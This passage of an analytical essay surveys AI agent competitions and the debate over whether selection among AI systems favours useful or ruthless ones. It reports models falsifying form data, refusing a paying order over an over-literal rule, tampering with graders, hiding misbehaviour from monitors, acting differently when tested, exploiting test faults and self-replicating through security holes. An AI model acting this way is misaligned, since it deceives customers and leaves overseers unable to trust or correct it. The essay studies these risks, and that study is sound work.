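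Andon Labs ran a similar contest with stricter rules, which banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each ran five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
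| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by spending the least. It even turned away a paying customer's order because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too literally. A model that did nothing would have beaten all three. Fable 5.2 was much better at finding customers but spent heavily on advertising, and it lost between $95 and $503 per business. Advertising is a gamble that has little time to pay off in 77 hours, so the ranking reflects how much each model was willing to spend more than its business sense.

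Gemini 4 Neon was the least scrupulous model but still came last. It twice entered false birth dates on forms, which Fable 5.2 refused to do, and promised customers things it did not yet have.

General capability may not be high enough yet for this work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index.

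Trading contests produce clearer rankings but involve even more luck. In the first season of Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in late 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money for 17 days. They could use leverage, which means borrowing to bet more than they had. Qwen3-Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. GPT-5 finished last despite being among the strongest models of its time on general tests, so capability as measured by those tests did not predict the order.

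Each model had only one run, though. Suppose a trader with no skill holds a position worth five times its own money, in a currency whose price typically moves 3% a day. Its wealth then moves about 15% a day, which gives a standard deviation of roughly 62% over 17 days, ignoring compounding. A gap of 85 percentage points between the best and worst of six such traders would not be unusual. To separate skill from luck, the organisers would have to run each model many times over different periods. One short season also favours large bets, as ten rounds did with the 60% coin.

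### Bluffing and catching bluffs

In poker and games of hidden roles, the rules permit deception, so skill at the game and cunning overlap. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself and then beat groups of five professionals. It had learned to bet with weak cards at a frequency opponents couldn't exploit, so it did not need to understand what any of them believed.

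That result also shows that a fair ranking needs many games. Pluribus played the professionals for 10,000 hands, and the researchers used a statistical method to remove much of the luck. Its average winnings were still only about twice their standard error.

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances in private and then move all at once, so any of them can break a promise. Meta's Cicero, a program built for the game in 2022, plays better than most people. To find out why, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and human players in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Cicero consistently outplayed people through strategy but had trouble with deception and persuasion.

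It is less clear whether skill at deceiving rises together with skill at detecting deception. In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers must identify them through discussion. In 2025, the company Foaster ran a contest in which one model played all the werewolves and another played all the villagers, and then the two swapped roles. GPT-5 won about 97% of its games against six other models, so it must have been good at both deceiving and detecting deception.

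Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) rated 18 models separately on deception and detection in *Among Us*, named after a video game in which hidden impostors kill their crewmates and then deny it. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, were much better at deceiving than at catching deceivers.

If that gap is general, it matters for McNally and Jackson's model, in which deceivers spread once they escape notice often enough. Better AI models would then make deception more profitable, even when everyone uses the same one. But Among Us players have only each other's words and a few sightings as evidence, whereas a buyer who can check a delivery or ask for a receipt doesn't need to be good at spotting lies.

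### Reasoning models in public-goods games

More capable models might also do better by cooperating, as the high-scoring students did in long games, but two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models cooperated less.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public-goods game with four players. Each gets 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a shared pool, which then doubles and is divided equally among the four. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while its reasoning model o1 contributed 20% of the time. These are the possible payoffs in three cases:

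| Choices | Payoff for keeping | Payoff for contributing |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | — | 200 |
| One keeps, three contribute | 250 | 150 |
| All four keep | 100 | — |

Keeping the points earns a player 50 more than contributing them, whatever the others do. A lone reasoning model would beat each of its three partners by 100 points. But if each model played only with its own kind, contributing at these rates would earn GPT-4o an average of 196 points and o1 only 120. In repeated games, Li and Shirado found that groups of only reasoning models gained about 80% less than groups with none. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the two models differ in other ways, but GPT-4o also contributed less when asked to reason step by step.

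In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) let models choose repeatedly between a group whose members could spend points to reward or punish each other and a group without this option. Some ordinary models built up a high level of cooperation and kept it, while reasoning models such as o1 struggled to cooperate at all. The option to punish was not enough to ensure cooperation, because punishers give up points and each player does better if someone else punishes.

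Newer models do not clearly defect less. The six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in 2026 also defected consistently in single games, though they cooperated much more once they could sign binding contracts. A model that can calculate that defecting is profitable can also calculate when a contract has made it unprofitable, so stronger reasoning need not reduce cooperation under better rules.

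Less cooperation among agents can benefit others. In a public-goods game, cooperation benefits all the players, but in the Arena, cooperation between sellers often means fixing prices at the customers' expense. When GPT-5.6 Sol broke its agreement on the price of drinks, it cheated two rivals and charged its customers a cent less.

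## Will selection among AI systems favour useful systems or ruthless ones?

Contests such as Vending-Bench compare AI models at one moment, but developers build new models from the ones that did well. Over many generations, this could favour systems that serve people or systems that exploit them, and researchers disagree about which to expect.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems even if nobody wants them. He expects AI systems to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, since they vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates. He predicts that companies and armies that want to beat their rivals will adopt whichever systems work best and remove human checks that slow them down. For example, a company whose AI system has produced good advertisements for a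 year may stop giving it detailed instructions, then let it use the company's bank account.

Hendrycks compares a system that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second has every option the first has, plus others, so it should do better whenever breaking the law would be an advantage. He expects deception and power-seeking to spread for similar reasons. He also expects that if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

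This argument assumes that the less restricted system chooses well. Suppose a company gains 10 by breaking a rule if nobody notices and loses 30 if somebody does. With a 20% chance of discovery, breaking the rule gains 2 on average. With a 30% chance, it loses 2. A system that thinks the risk is 20% when it is 30% would earn more under the strict rule. A strict rule can also be an advantage if others can verify that the system follows it, because partners then have less need to monitor the system. The freedom to break rules is therefore worth most to very able systems that outsiders can't inspect, which are the ones that worry Hendrycks.

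"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals are selfish in this sense, and an AI system that takes over someone's job often is too. A system can therefore be both selfish and useful to its buyer. One of Hendrycks's own examples of evolution in software shows selection favouring usefulness. Microsoft made its browser, Internet Explorer, hard to avoid, but people switched to Chrome because Internet Explorer was slow and unreliable.

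### Breeding instead of natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs differ in temperament, pass it on, and leave different numbers of puppies. Yet many breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this definition, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

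Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the breeders' wishes determine which traits spread, and some breeders may want traits that harm other people.

They also point out that AI evolution differs from typical natural selection because engineers create new variants through large, deliberate changes and have some idea what these will do. Developers also borrow from each other, so an AI system has no clear line of descent, which Boudry and Friederich think weakens natural selection. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels see borrowing as a danger. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes from unrelated bacteria, and that an AI system might similarly find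 and add whatever code it needs to survive. Both views can be right, since borrowing makes it harder for one lineage to build up its own trait but lets a trait spread quickly once it exists.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled agents that deliberately change themselves by generating many variants and keeping the best. If learning works well enough, these agents adapt faster than agents that rely on natural selection alone. But if they use the wrong test to choose the best variant, more searching only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

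For example, suppose one action succeeds in 60% of generations and the alternative succeeds in the other 40%. A lineage then grows fastest if 60% of its members choose the first action. If the test instead rewards an 80% share, the lineage loses about 0.105 of log growth per generation, however many variants it tries. The overconfident trader fell behind the accurate one at the same rate, because Kelly's mathematics applies to both cases. Natural selection on real results can eventually correct the error, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow.

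### Who controls copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in a 2026 paper that AI may soon become able to evolve. The Living Library's summary, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Ecosystem scenarios could bring what Szathmáry calls a major transition in evolution, a change on the scale of the first many-celled organisms. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes his warning that evolvable AI could "replace or at least dominate humans". The three researchers want central human control over how AI systems reproduce.

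In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that the ecosystem scenario would be dangerous but thinks it is further away. One of the other side's main examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on coding problems. Boudry argues that this is still selective breeding because people chose the problems. He contrasts it with Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there although nobody selected for them.

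Müller and colleagues object that central control is already weak. Anyone can copy and alter a model once its developer has published it, and many users then decide which versions spread. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred crops and dogs without central control, and that their different preferences produced many breeds. This is a good answer where users want different things, but it is weaker for anything that most users want, such as an agent that gets them a better deal from strangers.

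Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding AI for intelligence affects who is in control, unlike breeding animals for traits like fur colour or milk. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and uses accounts can affect who controls it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions an OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

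That incident partly supports both sides. The agents were harder to control than any chess program. But they behaved ruthlessly without having reproduced in the wild for generations, so ruthless behaviour does not require the kind of natural selection that Müller and colleagues fear.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security holes to do so. They accept that this is not yet evolution, but say it could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

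Boudry agrees that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be hard to eliminate, because attempts to remove them would select for those that escape. Suppose there are a million copies, 100 of which have an inherited way of hiding. Each clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones:

| Clean-ups | Ordinary copies left | Hidden copies left | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
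| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 96% |

If both kinds multiply equally fast between clean-ups, their numbers recover but their shares stay the same, so the third clean-up would remove only about half of all copies.

Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely kill off their hosts, but admits that human hunters drove several large species to extinction. That exception matters because intelligence gave the hunters their advantage. Boudry answers that dangerous AI systems would have to compete with friendly ones.

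The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues argue that when society could collapse, governments should prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that too much caution can also do harm, as when governments suspended a COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, even though the disease itself carried a higher risk of them. He still supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

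### Useful systems and systems that look useful

Even complete control over copying doesn't guarantee that developers get what they want. Hendrycks points out that a system can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had them, so deception can't explain where they came from. Natural selection could produce such motives gradually, but only if developers failed to notice and correct them over many generations. Boudry adds that language models only seem to deceive, because they imitate deceptive people in their training data. He also argues that once a model is in use, whether it is copied in the future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

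This may be true of a single conversation, but a model that deceives its testers is more likely to reach the market and become the basis for the next one. This can happen without the model having any goal of reproducing, just as careless laboratories multiplied in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation without intending to mislead anyone.

Boudry also says that developers retrain models when they find deceptive behaviour. But retraining removes only the deception they find. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment that penalised reasoning models when their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

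Müller and colleagues point out that rare failures are hard to find by testing behaviour alone. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure, but if customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Boudry answers that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits without understanding their genes, and Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that unexpectedly became poisonous. But an AI system, unlike a potato, can behave differently when it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when a prompt told it that the environment was measuring its behaviour.

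Hammond and colleagues name both competition and human writing as sources of dispositions such as aggression or dishonesty. Boudry's explanation, that models imitate deceptive people, describes the second source. A model that learned to lie by imitation can still win a contract by lying, and selection can then spread the habit.

Selection can also produce undesirable capabilities. Agents that train against each other must keep finding new ways to win, and some of the skills they develop may be dangerous elsewhere. Developers may select against a disposition to deceive but leave the ability intact. Müller and colleagues point out that even if a developer selects for obedience, social media platforms may later select for posts that spread or get past filters. Boudry reasonably calls this breeding by people with bad intentions, but the resulting systems could be just as ruthless.

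### Does the market reward safety?

Boudry and Friederich's best evidence against Hendrycks comes from aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its safety standards.

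Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has too many uses for regulators to list every way it might fail, as they can for a reactor, and that even its makers understand it poorly. They think these differences make AI harder to make safe but give no reason to expect selection to favour selfish systems.

A third difference, which may matter more for ruthlessness, is that the buyer of an AI system may not be the person it harms. Airline passengers choose the airline and are on the plane if it crashes. A company that buys an AI sales agent is not the one the agent lies to, so it may prefer an agent that lies well. Market pressure favours safety most reliably when the buyer bears the harm, or when the law makes the buyer pay for it. The same developer might therefore sell an honest medical assistant and a dishonest negotiator, and satisfy the buyers of both.

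Companies and their AI systems might even come to succeed or fail together. In *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology), the biologist Rainey explains that these combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation before selection could act on them as wholes.

### A tree of self-designing systems

In Harris's model, AI systems design their own successors, but people decide how much computing power those successors get. People in this dispute often confuse these two kinds of control. The possible designs form a tree. Each system is a point on it, with branches leading to the successors it might design, and no path leads back to an earlier point.

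Fitness is not guaranteed to rise in such a tree. A system could design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, until fitness approaches zero. Harris therefore judges a system by its lineage exponent, the long-run average growth of its whole line of descendants. For example, a system with fitness 3 whose descendants all have fitness 1 eventually loses to a system with fitness 2 whose descendants all have fitness 2.

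Harris's condition that every system has some chance of producing a copy that goes on copying itself unchanged, which he calls locking, prevents good designs from getting lost. Suppose the first system has fitness 2 and a tenth of its successors are locked copies. The other successors and all their descendants have fitness 1. These are the shares in later generations:

| Generation | Locked copies with fitness 2 | Average fitness |
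|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 4 | 47% | 1.47 |
| 6 | 78% | 1.78 |
| 11 | 99% | 1.99 |

Without locked copies, average fitness would stay at 1. If some line later reached fitness 3, its locked copies would overtake the earlier ones. Unlocked systems can't keep up with the best locked ones, because they lose at least a tenth of their successors to locking in every generation. If fitness has a ceiling, average fitness therefore approaches the highest value that any line can reach. Without a ceiling, a new system may be so fit that it outweighs all earlier copies, even if many of its own successors are useless. Unfit systems can then repeatedly make up a large share of the population.

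Developers who save old models and can run them again have something like locked copies. But the theorem also requires a copy's fitness to stay the same forever, which is doubtful for a deceptive system because evaluators learn. Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out how evaluators respond.

### How strong is selection for deception?

When capability and deception are independent and add to fitness, Harris's result holds however small the reward for deception is, and the size of the reward affects only how fast deception spreads. Suppose capability contributes 3 to the fitness of two lines of systems that start out equally common. If deception adds 1 to the fitness of one line, that line is ten times as common as the other after eight generations. If deception adds only 0.1, reaching that ratio takes about 70 generations. With a new generation every three months, that is more than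 17 years, which gives evaluators time to respond. But Hendrycks expects that AI systems could eventually go through many generations in minutes.

Deception may not simply add to fitness either. Suppose it still adds 1, but people shut down any system they catch deceiving. A deceptive system with a capability of 3 then has an expected fitness of 4 times its chance of escaping detection, compared with 3 for an honest one. Honest systems are fitter on average if people catch more than 25% of deceivers in each generation. At a capability of 9, the threshold falls to 10%. More capable systems have more to lose, but they may also be harder to catch. If they are, capability and deception are no longer independent traits.

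### Replacing judgement with objective tests

Harris proposes allotting computing power to AI systems by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, to remove the reward for deceiving people. If a program checks the systems' mathematical proofs, for instance, flattery won't earn them more computing power. But Harris accepts that systems could still evolve to exploit flaws in the test.

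Suppose one system solves 70 of 100 coding problems correctly. A second solves 60 but exploits faults in the automatic checks to pass another 20, so it scores 80 and gets more computing power. The test favours the less capable system even though no human judge is involved. An objective count can be a poor measure of what people want, as when laboratories multiply by publishing papers.

Developers can inspect the winning solutions to catch such tricks. But if they reduce a system's computing power when they find one, systems again gain by fooling people. Keeping some tests secret and replacing them often would give systems less chance to adapt to any one test. Harris's proposal probably works best where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with computer-checked proofs. It is harder to apply to tasks such as advising a patient, where nobody has a complete test of success.

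Even a test that measures usefulness well may not prevent a disaster. Average usefulness can approach its maximum while a few dangerous systems remain. If a million systems are running and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic, there is a 63% chance that at least one is.

### When people and AI evolve together

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would depend on people and therefore treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution tests this idea. In the model, an aligned system gives up some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed one uses all of its resources to reproduce. Dependence alone doesn't favour alignment, because people who prosper can support every lineage, including those that did nothing to help.

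When systems in a lineage share technology and therefore fail together, alignment can act as insurance if people restore mainly the systems that helped them. Suppose that in nine periods out of ten, a self-directed system leaves 2 successors and an aligned one leaves 1.5. In the tenth, the whole lineage fails, and people restore every aligned system but no self-directed ones. A lineage with only self-directed systems grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. As in Kelly's betting problem, a mixture gives the best long-run growth, here with 40% of systems aligned.

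The advantage shrinks if self-directed systems can also recover, either because people restore them by mistake or because they restore themselves:

| Self-directed systems that recover | Aligned share with the fastest long-run growth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 31% or more | 0% |

Butler's hope therefore depends on people knowing which systems helped them and on AI systems continuing to need people. Lo and Zhao show that selection can undermine both conditions. AI systems may evolve ways to restore themselves, or become so numerous that people can restore only a small share of them. People may also stop checking, because everyone benefits from aligned AI but only those who check bear the burden. This last result depends on natural selection acting on whether people check, but a law could make checking compulsory much faster than selection could remove it.

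Selection may also favour too little alignment. If the human population shrank whenever fewer than half of AI systems were aligned, it would still shrink with a stable aligned share of 40%. But as long as AI systems can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI systems that depend on it. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, this prevents AI from driving people to extinction.

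People can also penalise systems that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao find that genuine alignment wins only if the penalty is neither too weak nor too strong. One way this can happen is if evaluators sometimes penalise the wrong systems. Suppose they penalise 90% of self-directed systems, 10% of aligned ones, and none of those that only pretend to be aligned. Without a penalty, the three kinds have fitness 2, 1.5 and 1.4. With penalties, their average fitness is:

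| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Pretending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.40 |

The strongest penalty favours pretenders because it punishes honest systems for the evaluators' mistakes. Better evaluation would fix this, but a larger penalty would make it worse. Lo and Zhao also find that alignment achieved through restrictions gradually disappears once they end, unless people keep rewarding it.

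### Observations that would favour each side

On the control of copying, Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable limits to tell breeding from an ecosystem. Regulators could start with AI copies that nobody is deliberately running. If these soon disappear, or don't change from one copy to the next, Boudry's view gains support. If later copies survive removal better than earlier ones because of inherited changes, the scenario that Müller and colleagues fear has begun, though a single escape would not be enough to show this.

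Scores on developers' own safety tests can't show whether developers are selecting for honesty or only the appearance of it. Boudry cites evidence that newer models do better on alignment tests, but both sides would predict this. Tests that developers neither see nor use in training would give better evidence. If deception falls on those tests too as models become more capable, domestication is working, but if it falls only on the familiar tests, developers are selecting for better concealment.

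One way to assess market pressure is to look at what happens after an AI product harms someone other than its buyer. Hendrycks's argument gains support if customers keep buying the product and competitors copy it. If customers leave or courts make it unprofitable, the AI market is working more like aviation.

Researchers could test Harris's theory by letting AI systems design successors in three isolated populations and allotting computing power by human ratings in the first, by automatic tests in the second and at random in the third. Harris's model predicts that deception of human evaluators will increase most in the first population, while the second may produce more systems that exploit faults in the tests. If deception increased just as much in the third, the cause would be how the systems design their successors, and changing how people allot computing power would not stop it.
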